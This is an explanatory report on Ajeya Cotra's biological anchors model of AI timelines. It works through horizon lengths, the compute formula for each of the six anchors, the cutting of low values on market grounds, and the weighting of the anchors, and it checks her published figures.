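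On one view, most of the training has a short horizon, because a model learns most of what it needs by predicting what comes next and gets constant feedback on those predictions. The concepts it learns this way would transfer to other skills, which would then need very little extra training.

The opposite view is that some abilities can only be learned over long horizons and need a significant share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%. Even a small share would dominate the total. If 1% of data points last 10⁹ seconds, the average is at least 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, however short the others are. Spreading the data points evenly over horizons of 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to 10⁹ seconds gives an average of about three and a half years.

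The remaining view is a compromise, in which the number of data points falls exponentially as the horizon gets longer. Some fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon. The same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. This is a simple way to represent partial transfer, where practice on short tasks makes longer ones easier to learn without replacing them entirely. With ten horizons from 1 second to 10⁹ seconds, and all the remaining data going to the longest, the average in seconds is

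$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{8} q(1-q)^k \, 10^k + (1-q)^9 \, 10^9$$

The result depends enormously on q. Cotra gives the answers for 0.2 and 0.8, and the same formula gives the other two.

| q | Share of data points at the longest horizon | Effective horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1 billion | 9 seconds |

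When q is 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but those data points make up more than half of all the training experience. Each step up in horizon length makes a data point ten times longer, so longer horizons take up more of the total unless the number of data points falls by at least a factor of ten at each step, which happens only when q is 0.9 or more.

Nobody has measured q, and the model doesn't use this formula to choose between the three ranges. When Cotra began the project, the most intuitive view to her was that long horizons dominate. By the end she was very uncertain, and she thought differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had spoken to.

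### The argument for long horizons

Cotra takes long horizons seriously mainly because she thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The virtual worker she imagines would need to pick up unfamiliar jobs, and the automated scientist would need to absorb new ideas faster than human colleagues could explain them. No training set could fully cover those jobs and ideas in advance.

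The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, is nowhere near that efficient. It uses the same simple rule to adjust all the parameters slightly after each batch of examples. Professional StarCraft players reach their level in a few years, while AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Since decades of work hadn't made the method dramatically more efficient, Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write by hand a learning algorithm as good as a human's.

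The alternative is meta-learning, using gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. Cotra thinks evolution did something similar. Over hundreds of millions of generations, each typically lasting months or years, it selected animals whose brains were good at learning. If natural selection needed a whole lifetime to favor the better of two learners, a developer comparing two similar models might need a comparable amount of subjective time. This argument concerns how long each data point lasts and doesn't imply that developers would need as many data points as evolution did. The evolution anchor's assumption is closer to that.

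Cotra thought the argument fitted the evidence available in 2020. Meta-learning had produced only limited results, and no model had convincingly learned anything that would take a person more than a few minutes. She estimated that training a model to learn new video games quickly would have cost $200 million, and nobody had a good reason to spend that much on one. The limited results were therefore what one would expect if meta-learning needed both larger models and longer horizons, but also if it simply didn't work very well, so they give the argument only modest support.

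### Ways to shorten the horizon

Even if a task's consequences take years to appear, training doesn't necessarily have to wait for them. Developers can train the model to imitate experts, or have people reward behaviour they expect to turn out well. Cotra compares this to raising children, who brush their teeth for a parent's approval long before they could see any benefit. This approach works only as well as the people's judgement, so it is less useful for tasks where nobody knows what good behaviour looks like.

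Developers can also break long tasks into short ones. A person deciding whether to sell a company usually reasons in steps that each take a few seconds or minutes. A model could learn these steps, chain many of them to make a decision, and then train to reach the same decision directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, learned in a similar way, by searching many moves and then training to predict the results of the search.

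Alternatively, the skills with long horizons may be simple and need few examples. In Cotra's toy case, a simulated body has to learn how to move and which direction to go. Moving is complicated but gives feedback at every step, while finding out whether a direction is right takes 10,000 steps. If learning to move takes a million data points and choosing the direction takes ten, the average horizon is only about 1.1 steps. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's Dota system, which beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, even though games lasted around twenty. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with a mediocre overall strategy.

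Some valuable work also has fairly short horizons to begin with. Cotra thought that models trained with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service and routine programming. Much of medicine, law and venture capital consists of separate cases that take hours or days. A model that handled those cases well would add a lot of value even if people still managed long-term relationships, though that alone might not be transformative.

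Epoch's review gives considerable weight to such shortcuts. It concludes that multiplying the data requirement by a task's natural horizon would overestimate the compute needed for training, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. It also tentatively concludes that horizon lengths are too hard to measure for the formula to give reliable estimates for transformative AI. In the discussion that followed, the reviewer defended Cotra's broad distribution as a reasonable response to this difficulty, but suggested leaning towards shorter horizons because researchers had so often turned long tasks into short ones.

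The main argument on the other side is that long tasks are hard to repeat enough times for training. Having a model start a billion businesses is much harder than having it predict a billion words. AI Futures Project points out that even a billion playthroughs of a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours. If some skills do need huge numbers of long examples, transfer from shorter tasks would have to make up for the shortage.

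Recent models suggest that a lot does transfer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. Cotra observed in 2020 that no model had learned to do anything lasting more than a few minutes, which is no longer true. But METR's estimate is only indirect evidence for the short range, because developers rarely publish how much of their training goes to long tasks. Finishing a 16-hour task with familiar methods may also require less than learning a new profession on the job, which is the ability Cotra's argument depends on.

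## Calculating the training requirement under each of six anchors

Four of Cotra's six anchors share one formula. It multiplies the computation a model performs per subjective second, F, by the length of a data point in subjective seconds, H, and by the number of data points, which depends on the parameter count, P:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

The three neural network anchors take F and P from the brain estimate, and K and α from research on how data needs grow with model size. The genome anchor uses the same values except for P, which is set to the size of the human genome. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra estimates a total amount of biological computation instead of using the formula, then decides how far the real requirement might be from that total.

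### Drawing samples

Each input has a probability distribution, so the notebook uses random sampling to multiply them. For each sample, it draws a value for every input and multiplies these values to get one possible training requirement. The results of many samples form a distribution over training FLOP. The share of results below a given number of FLOP is the probability that this much computation would be enough.

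In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the forum post announcing the draft, Cotra wrote that the organisation Ought had helped her connect the notebook to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that users could see other people's forecasts for the inputs.

Two invented draws for the short-horizon anchor show how much the results can vary. Both use a K of 1,700 and an α of 0.8. With an F of 10¹⁵ and a horizon of 10 seconds, training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP. With an F of 10¹⁷ and a horizon of 100 seconds, it takes about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Making F 100 times larger and the horizon 10 times longer therefore increases the training requirement by a factor of about 40,000.

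### Why model size counts almost twice

The extra increase comes from P. Cotra assumes that a model has about one parameter for every 30 FLOP it performs per subjective second, so a draw with a large F also has a large P and needs more data. Writing P in terms of F gives

$$\text{training FLOP} = H \times K \times F \times \left(\frac{F}{10^{1.5}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

which grows as F to the power 1 + α. When α is 0.8, multiplying F by ten multiplies the training requirement by 10¹·⁸, or about 63. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude, which is exactly right when α is 1.

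This makes model size the main source of spread within each neural network anchor. If F could plausibly be three orders of magnitude above or below its median, that alone moves the training requirement by more than five orders of magnitude in each direction. The horizon adds only one and a half in each direction, because each anchor covers a horizon range of three orders of magnitude. Cotra still calls H her biggest uncertainty, and it varies by nine orders of magnitude across the three anchors together. But she handles most of that uncertainty by dividing the range of H among the anchors and weighting each one.

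The link between F and P also widens the distributions. If the notebook drew the two independently, a high F would often come with a low P, and they would partly cancel out. With α at 0.8 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude in both F and P, the two together contribute 1.8 orders of magnitude to the spread in training FLOP when P is tied to F, compared with about 1.3 if they were independent.

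### A small example: learning a new video game

Cotra's example of a model that learns video games as quickly as a person shows the formula at work on a smaller scale. With an F of 10¹¹, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a horizon of 3,600 subjective seconds, it gives

$$10^{11} \times 3600 \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that comes to about $200 million.

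Part 3 misprints this formula, with 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count. As printed, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion.

Cotra chose the model's size by comparison with a mouse, whose 10¹² synapses imply that its brain runs at about 10¹² FLOP/s. She had good evidence that mice can learn complex behaviour and less clear evidence for smaller animals, so she picked a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain. She notes that the tricks mice learn are simpler than video games, but evolution selected mice for surviving and reproducing, so a model of the same size trained specifically to learn games should be better at it than a mouse.

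### The three neural network anchors

The neural network anchors estimate how much compute it would take to train a model about as good as the brain with the methods developers already use for smaller models. Epoch AI points out that these anchors don't correspond to any process in biology.

At the central values, F is 10¹⁶ and P is 3 × 10¹⁴. The scaling rule from the video game example gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points for a model of that size. Multiplying this by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon. Multiplying that by each median horizon gives the results below.

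| Anchor | Median horizon | Product of central inputs (FLOP) | Median stated in Part 3 (FLOP) | Product divided by stated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 20 |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 7 |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 2 |

The products are all higher than Cotra's medians, but by different amounts. This is odd because only H changes between the three anchors. Each median horizon is 1,000 times longer than the one before, so the requirement should also rise by a factor of 1,000 each time, but Cotra's stated medians rise by a factor of about 3,000.

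Rounding could explain the discrepancy. Rohin Shah, who summarised the draft for the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, wrote that Cotra's distributions were centred on about 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon. The medians would then be about 3 × 10³¹ for the short horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium and 3 × 10³⁷ for the long. Measured in orders of magnitude, 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷ are each about halfway between two powers of ten, so they could round either way. Part 3 gives 10³¹ for the short horizon and 10³⁸ for the long one, while Epoch AI gives 10³² and 10³⁷, as one would expect if the same results had been rounded in opposite directions. All three sources agree on 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium horizon.

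That still leaves the products about six or seven times higher than Shah's figures. Shah also found a gap, but in the other direction. Starting from Part 2's median of 10¹³ data points, he got 10²⁹ FLOP per second of horizon, a tenth of what Cotra's distributions implied. He suspected this was because he had multiplied medians, while Cotra had multiplied whole distributions.

Shah may be right about the gap in his own figures. He describes the brain estimate as having a long tail of high values, and such a tail can make the median of a product higher than the product of the medians. But it can't explain the difference in the table, where Cotra's medians are below the product, because it would push them above it. Part 3 doesn't explain the difference either.

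The practical effect is fairly small, because a factor of seven is less than one order of magnitude and each of these distributions covers many. The spreadsheet also uses the full distributions, so rounding in the stated medians doesn't affect the forecast. The discrepancy matters more to someone checking the model by hand, because K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 won't reproduce the medians Cotra gives.

For the training run behind the long-horizon figure, Cotra imagines developers putting several copies of a model into rich simulated environments, where they compete and cooperate for rewards over episodes that last several subjective years. The hope is that this would favour general intelligence, as dealing with other people may have done among human ancestors, who benefited from being slightly more persuasive or better at deception than their peers. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a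 very small scale, with two teams of agents playing hide-and-seek in a simple simulation. Over many games, the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

Cotra also describes training without competition, in which a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel and gets feedback from a person only at the end. Developers would have to run the model much faster than real time, perhaps fitting those years into a few hours. Even then, people could be involved in only a tiny share of the training.

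### The genome anchor

The genome anchor also assumes that a transformative model has to learn some ability that took evolution many generations to select for, such as learning new skills efficiently, but it differs in how many parameters developers have to train. Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through possible large brains. Each genome contained instructions for growing a brain but was small by comparison. If researchers could do something similar, they would have far fewer parameters to adjust.

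The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes up about 750 megabytes. Cotra therefore centres P on 7.5 × 10⁸, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. She didn't adjust this for how well human designs would compare with the genome, or for how much of the genome relates to the brain, but she says a more careful version would have to consider both.

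The horizon has a log-uniform distribution between about 1 and 32 subjective years, with a median of around five and a half. Epoch AI explains that there aren't separate genome anchors for short and medium horizons because an animal's life gives very little feedback on how good its genome is, so the comparison makes sense only if each data point is long.

With the same K and α as before, the number of data points is

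$$1700 \times (7.5 \times 10^{8})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{10}$$

or nearly 30 per parameter. Multiplying by an F of 10¹⁶ and a horizon of 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds gives about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra's stated median is 3 × 10³³, which is about twelve times lower, and Epoch AI gives 10³³. As with the neural network anchors, the product of central values comes out too high, and Part 3 doesn't say why.

Either way, the genome anchor requires much less training compute than the long-horizon neural network anchor. Its horizon is more than five times longer, but it needs about 30,000 times fewer data points, so by the same hand calculation, training takes about 5,500 times less compute.

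The genome distribution is also narrower than the neural network ones, and Cotra gives two reasons for this. She is fairly sure how many bytes the genome contains but very unsure about the brain's FLOP/s. And a parameter count of 7.5 × 10⁸ is similar to that of models researchers had already trained, so an error in α matters less than it would for a model hundreds of thousands of times larger. The formula also narrows the distribution because P no longer depends on F, so a model that runs on ten times as much computation needs only ten times as much computation to train.

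Cotra describes two ways to interpret this anchor. The literal one, of which she is quite sceptical, is that researchers could design a transformative model with only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters after two to five years of trying. Such a model would perform over ten million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, compared with about 30 in her neural network cases. An ordinary neural network can be general because it has many parameters, and its designers don't need to know much about how the brain works. To remove nearly all of those parameters, the designers would have to replace them with their own detailed knowledge, which would be a large step back towards ordinary programming.

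Cotra thinks that if this were easy, researchers would already be doing it for language, games and images, because it would save a lot of computation. Even with the right design, nobody knows whether gradient descent could find a good model. Training might also need far more data per parameter than the scaling law suggests.

On a looser interpretation, the model is an ordinary large neural network and the genome only indicates how many long data points it needs. The model could learn most things from short data points, and the small amount that evolution stored in the genome might be roughly the amount that takes years of experience to learn. Cotra finds this more plausible, though she is somewhat sceptical.

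Cotra's main evidence against both interpretations comes from the video game example. Mice have essentially the same number of base pairs as humans, so if the genome determines the amount of training, a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain should need data for only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Assuming one data point per parameter, she calculates a cost of $2.25 million (her figures give $2.7 million). That is much less than $200 million, and researchers could easily have spent it by 2020. Nobody had a model that could learn a game in this way, which she took as substantial evidence that the genome anchor is wrong.

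The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two cost estimates calculate the amount of data differently. The $200 million estimate uses the scaling law, which gives more than 20 data points per parameter for a model of that size, while the $2.25 million estimate assumes only one. If both used the scaling law, the genome version would cost about $77 million, around a third of the $200 million estimate. It's much less surprising that nobody had spent $77 million on teaching a model to learn video games. The argument works only if one data point per parameter is a reasonable assumption for the genome anchor, and Cotra doesn't use that assumption when she calculates the anchor.

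### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor treats a child growing up as the training run. It takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

in that time. This is only about ten times as much computation as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Starting the count at conception instead of birth would make no real difference.

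Cotra doesn't think a developer could match a child's efficiency, so she multiplies the total by 1,000. For the neural network anchors, she multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by only ten, and she gives several reasons for the larger adjustment here.

Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets, from about 100 lifetimes of 32 years for GPT-3 to about 10,000 for AlphaStar. Neither was transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect that a more capable model would need less. The adjustment in the neural network anchors is larger than it first appears, because multiplying F by ten raises the training requirement about a hundredfold.

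Cotra also returns to Paul Christiano's comparison between technology and nature. She thinks the computation in a whole childhood is more like the energy needed to build an organ than the energy needed to run one, so the larger gap of three to five orders of magnitude applies.

Finally, evolution may have given babies some sense, at birth, of what faces look like, how objects move and how languages work. Developers might be able to give a model the same head start, but they would probably use extra computation to work out how, or to train the model until it caught up.

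None of these reasons leads to a particular number, and Cotra calls her choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. To express her uncertainty, she multiplies the brain's lifetime computation by a skewed log-normal distribution with a longer right tail. The median is three orders of magnitude and the standard deviation is about five. Under this distribution, there is a 50% chance that 1,000 times a person's lifetime computation is enough, but the requirement could be far higher.

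The resulting median is about 10²⁷ FLOP, which rises to 10²⁸ once Cotra removes amounts so low that companies could already afford them.

This anchor is hard to reconcile with the formula because it doesn't specify a model size. With 10²⁷ FLOP, a model with an F of 10¹⁶ could train for only 10¹¹ subjective seconds, or about 3,200 years, which is roughly as much experience as GPT-3 had. By the scaling law, a model of the central size would need about 6,500 times as much experience, even if every data point lasted only one second.

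Cotra considers two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. A transformative model might be much smaller than she expects, with an F of 10¹¹ or 10¹² and a similar number of parameters, and might need a horizon of only 1 to 10 seconds. The formula then gives between 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the unadjusted lifetime figure. She thinks such a small model is quite unlikely, since its design would have to be much more efficient than the brain's. Alternatively, within two to five years of trying, researchers might find a way to train a large model on vastly less data than current trends suggest, though she knew of no plausible way to do that.

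### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, counts all the computation in animal nervous systems, from the first neurons to modern humans. It assumes that a developer would need about as much computation as natural selection did, starting with something as simple as a few dozen randomly connected neurons.

Cotra multiplies the time since the first nervous systems evolved by the amount of computation going on at any one time. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10¹⁶ seconds, although it is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶.

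The amount of computation at any one time depends on the number of animals and the size of their brains. Nematodes, a group of small worms, number between 10²⁰ and 10²² today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. If the population is 10²¹, nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is nearly as much.

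There were far fewer humans for most of history, though, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra concludes that the average ancestor was more like a nematode than a person and uses the nematode figure for the whole period:

$$10^{16} \text{ seconds} \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

All these inputs are uncertain, and she hadn't researched them very thoroughly. The distribution therefore allows for different dates, populations and amounts of computation per worm, as well as for how machine learning models might compare with brains. She then multiplies it by another skewed log-normal distribution, with a median of zero and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The longer tail is on the left, so the overall median stays at 10⁴¹, but smaller amounts of computation get a substantial probability, which falls gradually as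 the amounts decrease.

Cotra could have lowered the evolution median, just as she raised the lifetime median, because evolution was wasteful in ways that a developer could avoid. The size of animal populations depended on how many animals the environment could support, and was probably much larger than the search for intelligence required. Luck also strongly affected which animals survived, whereas developers could design cleaner tests of the abilities they wanted.

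She left the median alone partly to keep the report simple, because this was the anchor she had spent the least time on. She also thought her estimate might be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Keeping the median where it was seemed like an "easy fudge" to make up for this.

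She had other reasons not to lower the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude. The long-horizon neural network already has a median of about 10³⁸, so the lowered evolution anchor would require less computation, even though it is supposed to represent a world where training methods work less well than gradient descent. She also expected some machine learning researchers to argue that even evolution's total computation wouldn't be enough, and wanted the distribution to include that possibility.

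Raising the lifetime anchor and leaving the evolution anchor where it is both make the forecast later, because the first increases the smallest training requirement and the second keeps the largest from shrinking. The argument for raising the lifetime anchor is stronger, because Cotra could point to models that had already needed hundreds or thousands of lifetimes of data. Her reasons for leaving the evolution anchor alone are mostly about keeping the anchors consistent and compensating for possible mistakes.

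A later check suggests Cotra didn't undercount by much. In a 2023 review of the evolution anchor, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated upper limits on the computation from the energy used over evolutionary history. The limit was 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if they converted that energy at the efficiency of the human body, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of the brain. Both are slightly below Cotra's median. If those limits are about right, there is less need for a fudge to compensate for missing computation. But they are within one order of magnitude of her median, which is a small difference compared with the spread of the distribution.

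Like the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor doesn't determine the model's size. Cotra suggests that developers might train a huge model with an F of about 10¹⁸ and a similar number of parameters. By the scaling law, 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to train it with a horizon of nearly three days. They could also train a smaller model on much more data, or start with a small model and enlarge it during training, as happened to animal brains during evolution.

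The table lists the six calculations from lowest to highest median. The numbers of data points for the neural network and genome anchors are calculated using K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

| Anchor | Calculation with central values | Result (FLOP) | Median stated in Part 3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds × 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷, or 10²⁸ without the lowest values |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 32 seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
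| Genome | 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 5.5 years × 2 × 10¹⁰ data points | 4 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 8.8 hours × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 1 year × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | 10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |

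## Combining the six estimates into one distribution

Cotra combines the six anchors, whose medians range from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, into a single distribution for the 2020 training requirement. She first reduces the probability of amounts that companies could already afford. She then gives each anchor a weight and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six are too low.

### Cutting the low values

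The lifetime anchor is the main reason for the cut. Although its median is 1,000 times the computation of a human childhood, it still gives a substantial probability that less than AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP would have been enough to train a transformative model. It also gives a large probability that some company could have trained one for between $30 million and $1 billion.

Cotra thinks the lifetime anchor conflicts with the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what people know about an asset's value. Many companies could have paid for a training run much larger than AlphaStar's. If a run that size were enough, one of them would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least models with a massive economic impact. Investors would also have valued AI companies much more highly. The anchor also implies that machine learning's contribution to the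 economy could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, with no intermediate growth. Cotra doesn't think markets are always efficient or progress always gradual, but she would still have expected AI to be adding much more value by 2020 if this anchor were right.

She treats the market argument as conclusive below 10²³ FLOP and as no evidence at all above 10²⁷. In between, its strength falls steadily with each order of magnitude. The share of probability that she keeps at x FLOP is therefore

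$$s(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < 10^{23} \\ \dfrac{\log_{10} x - 23}{4} & \text{if } 10^{23} \le x \le 10^{27} \\ 1 & \text{if } x > 10^{27} \end{cases}$$

which is a quarter at 10²⁴ FLOP, half at 10²⁵ and three quarters at 10²⁶. She then scales up what remains so that each distribution again adds up to 100%.

For example, a hypothetical distribution might have 10% of its probability below 10²³ FLOP, 20% spread evenly over the next four orders of magnitude, and 70% above 10²⁷ FLOP. The cut removes the whole 10% and half of the 20%, leaving 80% of the original probability. After rescaling, 12.5% of the probability lies in the middle range and 87.5% above it.

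This cut removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the other four. Half of the lifetime distribution was originally below 10²⁷ FLOP, so the cut removes roughly three fifths of that half. After rescaling, about 29% of the lifetime distribution is still below 10²⁷ FLOP, and its median rises to about 10²⁸.

The market argument is much stronger at the bottom of the range than at the top. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost $10 billion in 2020, and nobody had tried anything close to that. The definition of the 2020 requirement also gives researchers two to five years to work out a design, so a company might have had enough computation in 2020 without yet knowing how to use it. The stock market evidence is less vulnerable to this objection, because investors who expected the research to succeed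 would have bought shares in advance.

Larger training runs have since provided more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. If a run of that size doesn't produce a transformative model, that is evidence against a 2020 requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP, and also against somewhat higher requirements, since developers now have better algorithms. Someone updating the biological anchors model could move the cut upwards on that basis.

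### How the cut affects the weights

An anchor that gave a lot of probability to amounts now ruled out predicted less well than the others, so it should get less weight. Formally, this means multiplying each anchor's initial weight by the share of its distribution that wasn't ruled out, then rescaling the weights. Cotra instead considers the lost probability informally when she chooses the weights. Her charts don't show this loss, because the plotting software gives every curve the same total area, so a curve that loses its lower end gets taller.

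Her informal adjustment seems larger than the formula would give. She describes the market evidence as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, but losing 30% of the distribution reduces the weight by a factor of only about 1.4. Halving a hypothetical starting weight of 10% would leave 5%, while the 30% loss would leave about 7%. The difference matters mainly for the earliest dates, because the lifetime anchor has by far the lowest requirement.

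### Choosing the weights

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the *minimum* computation needed roughly follows that anchor's distribution. Several anchors could describe training runs that would work. If a short-horizon run would succeed, for instance, a long-horizon run using far more computation might succeed too, but only the smaller one counts. The training method doesn't have to match her description of the anchor, as long as the amount of computation does.

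| Anchor | Weight | Probability that this anchor or a cheaper one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |

These weights come from Part 3. Epoch AI instead gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. The three neural network anchors still total 65%, but the forecast is slightly later. This report uses Part 3's figures because it is the original source.

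Cotra first estimates a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one that requires less compute would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one that requires less compute would be. The evolution anchor gets the 10% difference between these figures. She then chooses weights for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which add up to 65%. The long-horizon anchor gets the 15% needed to reach 80%, so she never argues for that number directly.

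The 80% figure depends on treating the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default. This anchor uses ordinary assumptions about model size and data, and assumes the model must learn from episodes that last months or years, with no shortcuts. Cotra sees two main ways it could still underestimate the computation needed. Gradient descent might be unable to find a transformative model, perhaps because it would always get stuck at an inferior solution. Or it might work but need a vastly larger model or much more data.

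She finds no strong reason to be confident in either. Simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language modelling, which looks like an important part of many transformative tasks. Models in 2020 couldn't learn new skills quickly, but they may just have been too small. Her brain comparison implied that they should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her.

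The comparison with animals is a weak test, because it's hard to say how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for millennia to do it. Cotra wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she had been unsure what the framework predicted for the near future. She still took two more years of successful scaling as modest support for the 80%, since deep learning could have stalled in that time and hadn't.

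In 2020, Cotra thought that someone could reasonably put the figure closer to one third. That would raise the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to about 57%, if the 90% probability that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough stayed the same. Most of the probability would then be on requirements far beyond any foreseeable budget.

She chose the individual weights below the long-horizon anchor mostly by considering shortcuts. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because training on tasks that last hours or days should allow a model to do much more valuable work than training on seconds or minutes. Shortcuts also have to reduce the horizon less to reach the medium range. If learning new skills naturally has a horizon of several months, they have to shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, and by five or six to reach the short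 one. The short horizon still gets 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the computation in training.

The genome anchor gets 10% mainly because of its looser interpretation, though Cotra doesn't think it is much better than other ways to estimate how much long-horizon data a network needs. The lifetime anchor gets only 5% because of the market argument and models' greater need for data.

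By 2022, she had moved towards the anchors that require less computation. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explains that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough for a transformative impact, because the resulting systems could help build better ones. Her main reason for expecting long horizons had been that models would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, but they might be able to automate AI research without doing so. She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of around one subjective second. The median of the original short range was 32 seconds, so by her formula the new anchor needs about a thirtieth as much computation.

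*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes the opposite view of short horizons, arguing that existing models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that this rules out the anchor based on seconds. But in that anchor, the seconds refer to the length of the training examples for a model somewhat larger than the brain. Its median is about 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Epoch AI's projection. We can't infer from the success of much smaller models at short tasks whether training on short examples would be enough at that scale.

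### Requirements larger than any anchor predicts

The remaining 10% is the probability that none of the anchors would work, even if developers had all the data and training environments they needed, so it doesn't cover delays caused by a shortage of data. The evolution anchor's distribution already includes some requirements above its median of 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the 10% doesn't cover all requirements above that level.

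Cotra thinks a figure of 25% would be defensible but doesn't see how someone could justify 50% or more. Her main evidence is that machine learning had already made substantial progress on abilities such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's entire training run took less computation than animal nervous systems together perform in one second. If developers needed as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

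This is good evidence that developers can beat evolution on particular skills. It is weaker evidence about learning new skills efficiently, which Cotra thinks a transformative model may need and which AlphaStar didn't have.

She also points out that evolution wasted a lot of computation, and that 10⁴¹ FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. With that much, developers could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than existing ones and still use much more data than current trends suggest. Few experts have seriously considered what a training run that large could do, so she doubts that even experts could be confident it would fail. An expert could be very pessimistic about machine learning at any realistic scale and still agree with her 90% probability.

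The anchors don't indicate how large the requirement would be in the remaining 10% of cases. For her chart, Cotra invents a placeholder distribution and puts it to the right of the others. Without it, the plotting software would scale up the six anchors to fill 100% of the area, hiding the fact that they account for only 90%.

The placeholder affects the forecast only through its 10% weight, which the spreadsheet can reduce in later years. The model counts these cases as no transformative AI this century, so it never compares the placeholder with a budget. Cotra could centre the placeholder on 10⁴⁵ or 10⁶⁰ FLOP and get the same dates.

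### Why a mixture differs from an average

Cotra combines the distributions as a weighted mixture. Drawing a value from it means picking an anchor at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then drawing a training requirement from that anchor's distribution. There is a 10% chance of picking the placeholder instead of an anchor.

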